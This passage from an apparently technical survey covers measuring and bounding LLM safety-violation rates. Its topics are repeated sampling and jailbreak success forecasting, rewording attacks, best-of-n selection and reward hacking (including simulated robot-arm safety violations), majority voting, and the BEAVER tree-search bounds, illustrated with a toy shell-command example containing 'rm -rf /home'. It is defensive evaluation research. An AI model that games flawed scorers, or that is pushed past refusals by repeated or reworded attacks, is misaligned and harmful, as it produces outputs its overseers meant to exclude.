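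The Llama result also shows why a power law can't continue forever on a fixed set of prompts. Once n is much larger than 1/p for the most resistant prompt, the clean share falls exponentially. If truncation gives every violation a probability of zero on some prompts, those prompts never fail, and the clean share levels off above zero instead.

### Forecasting many draws from a few

Direct measurement is impractical when it requires thousands of draws on each of hundreds of prompts. The simplest forecast puts each prompt's observed rate into the at-least-one formula. This forecast tends to be too low because a prompt with no violations in 100 draws gets an estimated probability of zero, so its forecast stays at zero for any number of draws.

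Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fit a Beta distribution to the counts instead. (Their "best-of-N" is repeated sampling in the sense used here, since one success among N attempts is enough.) They choose the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. A count of zero is then consistent with many small success probabilities, not only zero. To forecast the share of prompts that will still have no success after N attempts, they multiply the share with none after n attempts by (n/N)^α.

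They tested this on 159 harmful queries in 12 combinations of three attack methods, two target models and two judges. Using 100 attempts per query, they forecast the percentage of queries on which at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed. The Beta forecast had an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple forecast. In one combination the true figure was 92.6%, the Beta forecast was 89.4%, and the simple forecast was 77.2%. The Beta forecasts were still too low in nine of the 12 combinations, by up to 6 points, and for a safety claim an underestimate is the more serious error.

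A larger α means that the clean share shrinks faster. Feng and colleagues write that risk grows rapidly when α is small, but their formula gives the opposite. Because this speed can differ between attack methods, a comparison based on single attempts can misidentify which method is the greater risk. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method had a lower success rate than another on a single attempt, but a higher one by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, it had succeeded on 92.6% of queries and the other on 75.2%.

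The power law is only an approximation for large n, and it needs a larger n to be accurate when most probabilities are small. For the Beta(0.5, 49.5) prompts, multiplying the clean share at 100 draws by (100/1,000)^0.5 gives 18.2% at 1,000 draws, while the exact figure is 21.7%. Feng and colleagues provide a correction that removes this error by adding β + (α − 1)/2 to both numbers of draws. No correction helps if the true distribution doesn't have a Beta shape, or if people's prompts after release differ from those in the test.

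Kazdan and colleagues fit the same kind of model but also choose which prompts to sample more. Prompts that often succeed provide little information about success probabilities near zero, so their procedure keeps sampling the prompts with the fewest successes so far. On coding, mathematics and harmful prompts, their forecasts were more accurate than those from a straight line fitted on logarithmic scales, which sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. Their reference data had 10,000 draws per prompt, so they could not check the model's accuracy for probabilities below about one in 10,000, although large services need forecasts for much lower probabilities.

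The length limit also affects these forecasts. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) applies the Beta approach to reasoning models at six limits between 128 and 4,096 tokens, and gives each question a separate success probability at each limit. A forecast made at one limit therefore doesn't apply at another, even with the same temperature and truncation.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how high the per-draw probability will be for the worst query in a large deployment. They call a query's per-draw probability its elicitation probability. A test with 1,000 queries gives an idea of the worst one in 1,000, but a deployment with 100,000 queries should include some worse than any in the test.

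The method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and takes the ten highest scores from the test. It then fits a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and extends the line to rarer queries.

On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the worst query's −log p by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ p has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase, the worst query in 10,000 will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. No query in the test had a probability close to either figure.

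Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances, using up to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The figure was 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the queries.

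Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because a model can compute that in a single pass without sampling. This leaves out every other wording of the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers estimated the probabilities by sampling 100 to 500 responses per query and checking each for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query's probability would exceed 50%.

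The method also assumes that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when they differ. A line fitted to ten points is also sensitive to which queries are in the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead fine-tunes the model itself so that forecasts of its worst-case risk become more accurate.

### When draws are not independent

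If someone sends the same prompt to the same model in a new conversation each time, and the software uses fresh random numbers, the responses are independent of each other. Other forms of repeated sampling can produce responses that are not independent.

Repeated draws under greedy decoding should be identical, but in practice they can vary. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models through a commercial interface at temperature 0. The responses were identical 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. A guarantee that depends on identical draws at temperature 0 could therefore fail even if the settings don't change.

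Draws can also be correlated. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, warns that temporary server conditions could affect many responses at once, which would make confidence intervals that assume independence too narrow.

People who retry often change the prompt too. If they continue the same conversation, the earlier refusal becomes part of the model's input, and the chance of a violation may rise or fall. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods that learn from earlier attempts. Rewording alone can change the chance of a violation greatly. Angell and colleagues used another model to write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful queries. For one query to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful response was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most harmful rewording. A user who rewords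 a question between tries may therefore need far fewer attempts than the formula gives for the original prompt.

If each draw has probability p of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in n draws is at least p and at most np, even if the draws are not independent. It equals p when either every draw is a violation or none is. For p = 0.001 and 1,000 draws, the bounds are 0.1% and 100%, and the chance is 63% if the draws are independent. A guarantee that uses np holds however the draws are related, but one that uses 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ can fail if a violation in one draw makes violations in others less likely.

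The unbiased estimator can't show whether draws depend on one another, because it averages over all groups of responses and ignores their order. A tester can instead split the draws into batches in the order they arrived and count the violations in each. With p = 1% and batches of 100, independent draws give an average of one violation per batch and a variance of about 0.99. A much larger variance means the violations come in clusters.

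### Counting any success or only repeated success

With repeated sampling, a prompt normally counts as a jailbreak if any draw is a violation. Monteuuis and colleagues propose counting it only if all k attempts succeed. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is pᵏ, and the overall rate is the average of pᵏ over prompts. For a prompt with p = 0.5 and ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99.9%, and the chance that all ten succeed is 0.1%.

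As the number of draws grows, the "any" count depends on how many prompts have probabilities near 0, while the "all" count approaches the share of prompts with a probability of exactly 1. Researchers can use the "all" count to check whether an attack works reliably, but a guarantee against harmful output needs the "any" count, because one success is enough to do the harm.

Monteuuis and colleagues found that attack success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when they required ten harmful verdicts instead of one. The drop reflects the judge's randomness more than the model's behavior, because requiring more verdicts made no difference when the judge's temperature was 0. For one attack method, the measured success rate over ten verdicts was 86% with the judge at temperature 0 and 32% at temperature 1. Some of the comparisons used only ten prompts, so the figures are rough, but the judge's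 decoding rule clearly belongs in the test's specification. If a test instead counts a violation when any verdict is harmful, a random judge raises the measured rate by adding false violations.

### One person retrying and many people asking once

A hundred responses can come from one person who sends the same prompt a hundred times or from a hundred people who each send one prompt. The expected number of violations is the same, but the chance of at least one can differ greatly. If each person's prompt is an independent draw from the same distribution, each response is a violation with the average probability p̄, however much the prompts vary. The chance of at least one violation among n people is then exactly 1 − (1 − p̄)ⁿ.

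The table uses the earlier three sets of prompts with an average of 1%. When one person retries, their prompt is a random one from the set.

| Use | All alike | Beta(0.5, 49.5) | One in 100 always fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person tries one prompt 100 times | 63% | 43% | 1% |
| 100 people try one prompt each, once | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 100 people try one prompt each, 10 times | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

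The average rate is enough to predict whether a service will produce any violation when each person asks once, but not when people retry or when the guarantee covers every prompt. Jones and colleagues calculated the same kind of risk from individual queries and found that it can be high even when no single query has a high elicitation probability.

The expected number of violations is the number of responses multiplied by the average violation rate, whether or not the responses are independent. Broadwater used this calculation to compare models on 90 prompts, with 100 responses to each at temperature 0. Counting only harmful responses, Gemma 3N E4B would produce about 5,361 violations per 100,000 responses and GPT-OSS-20B about 1,262. If any failure to refuse also counts, the figures are 19,504 and 1,715. Adding incoherent text raises the GPT-OSS figure to 7,821 and leaves Gemma's unchanged.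 Gemma's rate is about 2.5 to 11 times as high as that of GPT-OSS, depending on the definition of a violation.

For ordinary use, the hard part is estimating the average violation rate over the prompts people actually send. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a way to estimate it before release. Developers take past conversations with identifying details removed, have the new model write the next response, and check the results for misbehavior. They can later compare the forecast with the rate in real use. The method can miss rare violations. If the true rate is one in a million, a simulation of 100,000 responses will contain no violations about 90% of the time. A service that handles a billion requests should expect about 1,000 violations at that rate.

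In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare events in stages. They find the prompts with the most extreme responses, generate similar prompts whose responses are at least as extreme, and repeat. If each of three stages keeps the top 10%, the final group has a probability of 0.1³, or one in 1,000. They use this method to estimate, with as few as 200 evaluations, how often models write extremely long or repetitive responses.

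Eshra and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, so their estimates cover only variation between prompts. Their prompts are also artificial, and they say the results do not estimate how common the behavior is in real use. Angell and colleagues held each prompt fixed and measured the variation between sampled responses. A service that samples its responses has both kinds of variation.

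## How best-of-n selection can remove or amplify violations

With repeated sampling, a violation in any of the n responses counts, so more draws can only raise the chance of a violation. Best-of-n selection returns only the highest-scoring response, so more draws can raise that chance, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how the scoring function, or scorer, ranks violations.

### How selection changes each response's probability

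Suppose no two responses have the same score, and let F be the probability that a plain sample scores lower than response y. The system returns y if one draw produces it and the other n − 1 draws all score lower. The other draws do so with probability F^(n−1), and any of the n draws could be the one that produces y, so

q(y | x) ≈ p(y | x) × n × F^(n−1).

This leaves out the chance of drawing y twice, which is tiny for most long responses. Beirami and colleagues give the exact probability, (F + p(y | x))ⁿ − Fⁿ. It is the chance that every draw scores no higher than y, minus the chance that every draw scores lower than y.

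The density ratio is therefore about n × F^(n−1), which is never more than n. With n = 16, the highest-scoring responses become almost 16 times as likely, while a response with the median score becomes 1/2,048 as likely. A response becomes more likely only if it outscores about 83% of plain samples.

Best-of-n selection can multiply the probability of a response by at most n, whichever scorer it uses and even if scores tie. The system can return only a response that it has drawn, and the chance of drawing y at least once in n attempts is at most n × p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the chance of drawing y in a single attempt. Likewise, the chance that the system returns any violation is at most the chance that at least one of the n draws is a violation.

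### What the divergence formula measures

Researchers often summarize the effect of selection with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the responses that the new rule returns. The usual formula for best-of-n selection is

log n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula follows from the density ratio above, n × F^(n−1). The winning response's F is the largest of n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, and the average logarithm of that number is −1/n. The average logarithm of the ratio is therefore log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.84 nats for n = 16 using natural logarithms.

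Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. Suppose a model has two equally likely responses and the scorer prefers one. Selection can at most double that response's probability, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1. For prompts with one obvious answer, such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found that it gives too high a value even when n is about 20. The value could also be too high for harmful prompts if the model nearly always gives the same short refusal.

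Even if we know the exact divergence, we can infer little about how often violations occur. If there are no ties and each response is rare, best-of-100 selection has a divergence of about 3.6 nats whether the scorer ranks violations first or last.

### One violation rate under four scorers

Suppose violations make up 0.1% of plain samples. The table shows how often the system returns one under four scorers.

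| How the scorer ranks violations | n = 1 | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.1% | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 99% of them last, 1% first | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| No differently from other responses | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| First | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

As in the two-branch example, if the scorer ranks violations last, best-of-n selection returns a violation only when every draw is a violation, which has a probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰ at n = 100. If the scorer ranks violations first, the violation rate matches the at-least-one formula for repeated sampling. At n = 100 this rate is 9.5%, which corresponds to a density ratio of 95, close to the limit of 100.

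The scorer in the second row detects 99 of every 100 violations but gives the ones it misses its highest scores. Selecting with it reduces violations tenfold at n = 10, makes no difference at n = 100 and increases them tenfold at n = 1,000. At n = 100,000, 63% of the returned responses would be violations. Only one plain sample in 100,000 is a violation that the scorer misses, so a tester who checked it on 10,000 samples would have a 90% chance of seeing none.

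A guarantee for best-of-n selection therefore depends on how the scorer treats very rare responses, where testers have the least evidence. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if a scorer's faults affect only the top share δ of responses, they can change the average quality of the selected response by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ of the quality range. The faults have little effect until n approaches 1/δ, so testing with a given number of responses per prompt can't rule out a decline at a larger n.

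### What happens with real scorers

The scorer is often a reward model, a network that developers train to predict which of two responses people would prefer. When selection favors responses that the reward model mistakenly scores too high, researchers call it overoptimization or reward hacking.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this without paying people to judge every response. They treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true standard, used it to label pairs of responses, and trained smaller reward models on the labels. As n grew, the smaller models' scores for the selected responses kept rising, but the true score rose and then fell. It followed the curve

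true score = d × (α − βd),

where d is the square root of the divergence, and α and β depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β). The researchers chose this curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

More training data postpones the decline, but the benefit grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a standard of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 responses per prompt. The best true score that selection could reach grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of labeled comparisons. The paper varied M from 600 to 300,000, a 500-fold increase that raises √(log M) by only about 40%. Its theory also implies that the divergence should grow no faster than log M. These experiments measured average quality, so they don't show how selection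 changes the rate of a rare violation.

Huang, Block and colleagues explain in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) why a scorer that is accurate on average can still fail. If its average squared error on plain samples is ε², its average squared error on selected responses can be up to nε², and its average error up to √(nε²), because selection makes no response more than n times as likely. On a scale from 0 to 1, a scorer with ε² = 0.0001 has an average error of at most 0.01 on plain samples, but its average error on selected responses could reach 0.1 at n = 100 and 1 at n = 10,000. They proved that the loss in quality grows about this fast in some cases.

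They also tested Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. With n = 8,192, selection using a reward model of 1.4 billion parameters lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single response, while a reward model of 7 billion parameters raised it by 13.1%.

Failures are less common at small n. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 responses per prompt. The top-scoring eighth of responses was less accurate than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of which involved writing code. Even a reward model with 340 billion parameters failed this way, and selecting with it lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points.

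The distribution of the scorer's errors also matters. Gui and colleagues show that if the score equals the true quality plus independent, normally distributed error, selecting from more responses never lowers true quality. If the errors are occasionally enormous, very high scores eventually stop indicating quality, and the selected response becomes no better than a random one. It can be even worse than random if the errors are largest for bad responses, which could easily be the case for violations if the scorer's training data contained few of them.

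### Safety violations in simulated robots

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, directly measured violations by a model that controls a simulated robot arm instead of writing text. A violation meant breaking a safety constraint, such as touching an obstacle or a simulated human hand. Every five control steps, the model proposed n short sequences of movements. A physics simulator predicted the result of each sequence, and the system chose the one with the best combined score for safety and task progress.

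One study compared an exact simulator with three flawed ones. One misjudged the positions of objects, and the other two made the arm respond too strongly or too weakly. Over 60 test cases, raising n from 1 to 75 reduced the share of runs with a violation from 10.3% to 4.5% with the exact simulator, but only to 9.1% with the flawed ones. Some violations remained even with the exact simulator, because enough progress on the task could outweigh a predicted violation.

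In some groups of tasks, more candidates made the robot less safe. For the hardest tasks near people, with a simulated arm that responded too strongly, violations rose from 5 of 50 runs (10%) at n = 30 to 9 of 50 (18%) at n = 75. This is weak evidence, since the counts are small and the researchers highlighted this group because it showed the effect.

A separate comparison used the same saved decisions for every n. The system rejected any movement that the simulator predicted to be unsafe, then chose the remaining one with the best task score. The number of actually unsafe decisions rose from 95 with the first five candidates to 161 with all 75. The count left out decisions where none of the first five was predicted to be safe, which could explain part of the increase. The simulator had predicted that all of the unsafe choices were safe, so filtering on its predictions could not have prevented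 them.

### Limiting the effect of the scorer

In best-of-n selection, n determines both how many responses the system searches through and how heavily it relies on the scorer. Several alternatives control these separately, so a developer can draw more responses without relying more on extreme scores.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, propose drawing n responses and returning a random one from the top n/M. This keeps the density ratio at or below M however large n is. With n = 1,000 and M = 10, the system picks at random from the top 100. If violations make up 0.1% of plain samples and the scorer ranks them first, those 100 will contain one violation on average. The system then returns a violation about 1% of the time, compared with 63% for best-of-1,000. However, the method also selects less strongly for good responses.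 The scorer ranks the chosen response above a plain sample about 95% of the time, compared with up to 99.9% for best-of-1,000.

A similar method, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat, keeps drawing until a response reaches a fixed score. If 10% of plain samples reach the threshold, each of those becomes ten times as likely and all others become impossible. Best-of-n selection can't make a violation impossible, because all n draws could be violations.

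Huang and colleagues propose a method they call InferenceTimePessimism. It multiplies each response's raw probability by

max(0, (score − λ)/β),

where the developer chooses β and the system sets λ so that the probabilities add up to 1. The system samples from this distribution by accepting or rejecting plain samples at random. The weight rises only in proportion to the score, so one very high score has limited influence. With scores from 0 to 1 and β = 0.1, no response becomes more than about ten or eleven times as likely.

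In the GSM8K test with the weakest reward model, this method turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain. With the strongest reward model, it gained 12.4%, slightly less than the 13.1% from best-of-n selection. These results used the best β for each case, and many of the differences were within the margin of error.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead lower the scores of unusual responses. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal values on typical responses. Its predictions are less accurate on unusual responses, so the system subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each score. They test this with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning problems). The table shows accuracy at the best n and at n = 512.

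| Scoring method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the decline on every test. On the last two, however, choosing the most typical response without using the reward model's score worked better. Much of the benefit there may come from relying less on a poor reward model. The penalty could also miss violations that look typical.

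Khattar and colleagues tried soft selection, which picks a candidate at random but favors those with higher scores. With a simulated arm that responded too weakly, the best setting reduced violations from 7.8% of runs to 5.2%. No single setting was best for every type of error.

### What the theorems assume

The theorem for InferenceTimePessimism assumes that the scorer's average squared error on plain samples, ε², is small. It compares the method with a better distribution of responses and assumes the raw distribution covers it well. Coverage, C, is the average density ratio between the better distribution and the raw one. With the best β, the loss in average quality is at most a constant times √(C × ε²), and drawing more responses doesn't raise this limit. Choosing that β requires knowing C and ε², which a developer may not know.

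This limit is too loose to guarantee that violations stay rare. In the earlier example, the scorer misjudges only one plain sample in 100,000. If its score is off by 1 on those samples and exact on all others, ε² is 0.00001. C is always at least 1, so even without the constant, the limit on the loss is at least 0.3%, which is three times the violation rate of plain sampling.

Sriraman and Block assume instead that the scorer rarely misorders two plain samples. They proved that best-of-n selection with a well-chosen n is then close to optimal in win rate, the chance that the returned response is better than a plain sample. Huang and colleagues had found it suboptimal, but they measured average quality. Rare violations barely affect win rate, since replacing one response in 1,000 with a violation lowers it by at most 0.1 percentage points.

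Yu and colleagues prove a theorem about their penalty in a simplified setting where true quality is a linear function of the response's features. The theorem shows that the method can work in principle, but it doesn't cover the networks they tested.

The limit on the density ratio holds for any scorer. If plain sampling produces a violation with probability p, best-of-n selection returns one with probability at most np, and the top-n/M method with probability at most Mp. For this limit to guarantee a violation rate of at most 1% under best-of-n selection with n = 100, p must be at most 0.01%, however good the scorer seems.

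### Majority voting

Majority voting selects a response without a scorer. The system draws n responses and returns the most common final answer. When n is large, this is almost always the answer the model is most likely to give.

Majority voting removes violations when they are in the minority and amplifies them when they are not. Suppose there are only two possible answers and one is a violation. If the violation has a probability of 40%, majority voting returns it about 25% of the time with 11 draws and 2% with 101. If it has a probability of 60%, those rates rise to 75% and 98%. More draws therefore make the system safer on some prompts and less safe on others.

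The result also depends on how the system groups responses. In the original two-branch example, ten harmless responses have a probability of 6% each and the violation has a probability of 40%. If only identical responses count as the same answer, the violation wins almost every vote when n is large. If the ten harmless responses count as one answer, their combined probability is 60% and they usually win. A guarantee for majority voting must therefore specify the grouping method as well as the number of draws.

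## Proving probability bounds for a named decoding rule

The limits on best-of-n selection are calculated from the probability that a single response drawn by plain sampling is a violation. Drawing responses can only estimate that probability, so a bound based on a sample holds with some level of confidence, such as 95%. Anyone who has the weights can also compute next-token probabilities and add up the probabilities of whole responses, which gives a bound that doesn't depend on which responses were drawn. The proof covers one prompt, one test and one decoding rule.

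### How a tree of responses gives two bounds

BEAVER (Wadhwa et al., first posted December 2025, since revised) bounds the probability that a response passes the test, called the satisfaction probability. The probability of a violation is 1 minus the satisfaction probability.

The program stores responses in a tree, which the paper calls a token trie. The root is the empty response, and each branch adds one token. The probability of reaching any point in the tree is the product of the token probabilities along the path to it. The tips of the tree form the frontier. Each tip is a finished response that passed the test, a finished response that failed it, or an open branch that the program has not yet resolved.

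At each step the program takes the most probable open branch. If the branch is a finished response, the program runs the test and records the result. If the branch is unfinished, the program runs the network once (a forward pass) to get the probability of every possible next token, then replaces the branch with all its one-token extensions.

Every response the model could give is either a recorded response or part of an open branch, so the probabilities of the tips always add up to 1. The bounds follow:

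lower bound = total probability of the responses that passed

upper bound = 1 − total probability of the responses that failed

The gap between the lower and upper bounds is the total probability of the open branches. Both bounds are valid after every step because the lower bound counts every open branch as a violation and the upper bound counts none. The program stops when no open branch has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε, or when it runs out of forward passes.

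Wadhwa and colleagues proved that no method that expands one branch per forward pass can reach a given tolerance ε in fewer passes than BEAVER. An extension is never more probable than the branch it extends, so any such method must expand every unfinished response with a probability above ε, and BEAVER expands only those. Another method can still settle more prompts. On one task with the smallest model, a rule that favored parts of the tree where violations had already appeared used 30% more passes than BEAVER but left 122 prompts undecided instead of 143.

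### A shell-command example

The paper illustrates the method with a toy model that answers "Show me all files in the current directory, including hidden ones" with a shell command. A response fails if it contains `rm` (delete), `chmod` (change permissions) or `/etc/passwd` (a system file). The tolerance is 0.08. In the first forward pass, the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to `ls`, 0.15 to `echo`, 0.12 to `rm`, 0.05 to `chmod`, 0.05 to `cat` and 0.03 to an empty response.

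| Step | Most probable open branch | Probability | Action | Bounds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start) | 1.00 | expand | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | `ls` | 0.60 | expand | 0 to 1 |
| 3 | `ls -la` | 0.36 | expand | 0 to 1 |
| 4 | `ls -la`, finished | 0.30 | passes | 0.30 to 1 |
| 5 | `ls`, finished | 0.18 | passes | 0.48 to 1 |
| 6 | `echo` | 0.15 | expand | 0.48 to 1 |
| 7 | `rm` | 0.12 | expand | 0.48 to 1 |
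| 8 | `echo ~` | 0.10 | expand | 0.48 to 1 |
| 9 | `rm -rf` | 0.10 | expand | 0.48 to 1 |
| 10 | `echo ~`, finished | 0.10 | passes | 0.58 to 1 |
| 11 | `rm -rf /home` | 0.09 | expand | 0.58 to 1 |
| 12 | `rm -rf /home`, finished | 0.09 | fails | 0.58 to 0.91 |

Each of the eight expansions takes one forward pass, and the four tests require none. The most probable branches left have a probability of 0.06, below the tolerance, so the program stops. It has proved that the satisfaction probability is between 0.58 and 0.91, so the chance of a violation is between 9% and 42%.

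Much of this work was unnecessary, because a response that contains `rm` fails no matter which tokens follow. If the program tests unfinished responses too, it can reject `rm` and `chmod` as soon as they appear. This saves three forward passes and lowers the upper bound to 0.83. The shortcut is valid only for tests in which no later token can undo a violation.

### What the experiments proved

Wadhwa and colleagues ran BEAVER on five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and three tasks. In the privacy task, a response fails if it contains one of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron collection. In the code task, the model continues a C or C++ program, and the test checks for known insecure patterns. In the toxicity task, the model continues a sentence, and a classifier scores the result. Responses stopped at 16 tokens for the privacy task and 32 for the other two tasks. Each task had 300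 prompts, which combined a request with instructions that push the model to misbehave.

The researchers called a prompt risky if they could prove its satisfaction probability was below 0.9, and safe if they could prove it was at least 0.9. The table gives the number of risky, safe and undecided prompts.

| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
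| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

A "safe" verdict is weak here because a prompt can receive it even with a 10% chance of a violation on each draw, or a 65% chance of at least one in ten draws.

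The sampling method used for comparison draws responses at random and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones, so its bounds are also proven. On toxicity, BEAVER certified as risky 7.6 times as many prompts as the sampling method did across the five models, with less than a quarter of the forward passes. On code, the ratio was only 1.2. On privacy, the two methods gave nearly the same results, but the sampling method needed 13 times as many passes because it kept drawing the same few addresses.

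Ordinary statistics would do much better than that sampling method on the toxicity prompts. If 60% of the responses to a prompt are violations, about 12 of 20 sampled responses will be violations, which is enough for 95% confidence that the rate is above 36%. Twenty responses of 32 tokens take 640 forward passes, compared with BEAVER's average of 538 on this task. BEAVER adds certainty about each prompt, but it doesn't find risks that sampling would miss.

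Computing the bounds takes a modest amount of time at this scale. With 32 prompts running at once, each prompt took an average of 3.5 seconds for privacy and about two minutes for the other tasks. All 300 prompts of a task took less than 25 minutes on one high-end GPU, or on two GPUs for the largest model. For toxicity, running the classifier took most of the time.

To save memory, BEAVER drops very improbable tokens at each expansion. It adds their probability to the upper bound, as if every dropped response would pass, whereas top-p sampling would redistribute it among the remaining tokens. The bounds therefore still apply to the raw distribution. The gap between them can't shrink below the dropped probability, which averaged 2.4% on code.

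The bounds are only as exact as the probabilities the software returns. Two identical runs on Qwen3-4B gave different verdicts on 3 to 6 of the 300 prompts in a task because the server's probabilities varied slightly between runs.

The same verdicts can support a statistical claim about a population of prompts. Wadhwa and colleagues drew the 300 prompts at random from thousands of combinations of requests and instructions. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the combinations in the privacy task are risky for each of the five models. These combinations are adversarial, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary use.

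### Whether the proof covers other decoding rules

The paper's limitations section excludes every decoding rule except plain sampling. According to an appendix, the method works with any decoding strategy that stays the same throughout generation. Both statements are correct because the limitations section is about the numbers the researchers computed, while the appendix is about the algorithm.

The algorithm needs only a probability for each next token, given the text so far. Temperature, top-k, top-p, min-p and grammar constraints each produce adjusted next-token probabilities. If the program uses these, the probabilities at the tips of the tree still add up to 1 and the same proof works. But the adjustment changes the tree, so bounds computed for the old tree don't apply to the new one.

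The shell-command example shows how much the numbers can change with the decoding settings. The table gives results for its tree at several settings. Each calculation rejects `rm` and `chmod` at the first token and tests every finished response in the tree, however improbable.

| Decoding rule | Lower bound | Upper bound | Verdict at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 1 | safe |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.96 | safe |
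| Temperature 1 | 0.66 | 0.83 | risky |
| Temperature 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | risky |

A developer who verified the model at temperature 0.5 could publish a correct proof that the prompt is safe, while a user running the model at temperature 1 could prove that the same prompt is risky.

Wadhwa and colleagues did the same with Qwen3-4B, verifying the distribution each rule samples from. The verdict columns again give risky, safe and undecided prompts.

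| Decoding rule | Insecure code | Passes per prompt | Toxicity | Passes per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw distribution | 103 / 53 / 144 | 1,134 | 52 / 144 / 104 | 558 |
| Top-p 0.9 | 106 / 101 / 93 | 929 | 50 / 159 / 91 | 559 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 98 / 148 / 54 | 531 | 44 / 203 / 53 | 404 |
| Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.8, top-k 20 | 102 / 189 / 9 | 305 | 45 / 234 / 21 | 304 |
| Greedy decoding | 85 / 215 / 0 | 27 | 31 / 269 / 0 | 17 |

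On code, greedy decoding changed the verdict for 163 of the 300 prompts. Most of the changes in the table are from undecided to safe, and the number of risky prompts stays fairly steady until greedy decoding. This is reassuring for anyone who verifies at temperature 1 and deploys at a lower temperature, but it is an observation about one model and not part of the proof. The researchers did not test temperatures above 1, where violations are more likely to gain probability and proofs take more computation.

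Best-of-n selection doesn't fit this scheme directly, because whether the system returns a response depends on the other responses it drew. Applying a bound for one decoding rule to another requires a separate argument about density ratios.

### Lower bounds on very rare violations

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search the same kind of tree, but only for violations. Their method gives a proven lower bound on the chance of a violation but no proven upper bound, so it can show that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe.

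They begin with an example of what sampling misses. For one prompt and one model, they drew responses at two temperatures and computed 99% confidence intervals. At temperature 0.7 they saw no harmful responses, so the lower bound was zero. At 1.0 they saw four, and the interval jumped each time one appeared. A report based only on the test at 0.7 would have contained no evidence that the model could produce a harmful response.

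Their search uses the network's internal values to decide where to look:

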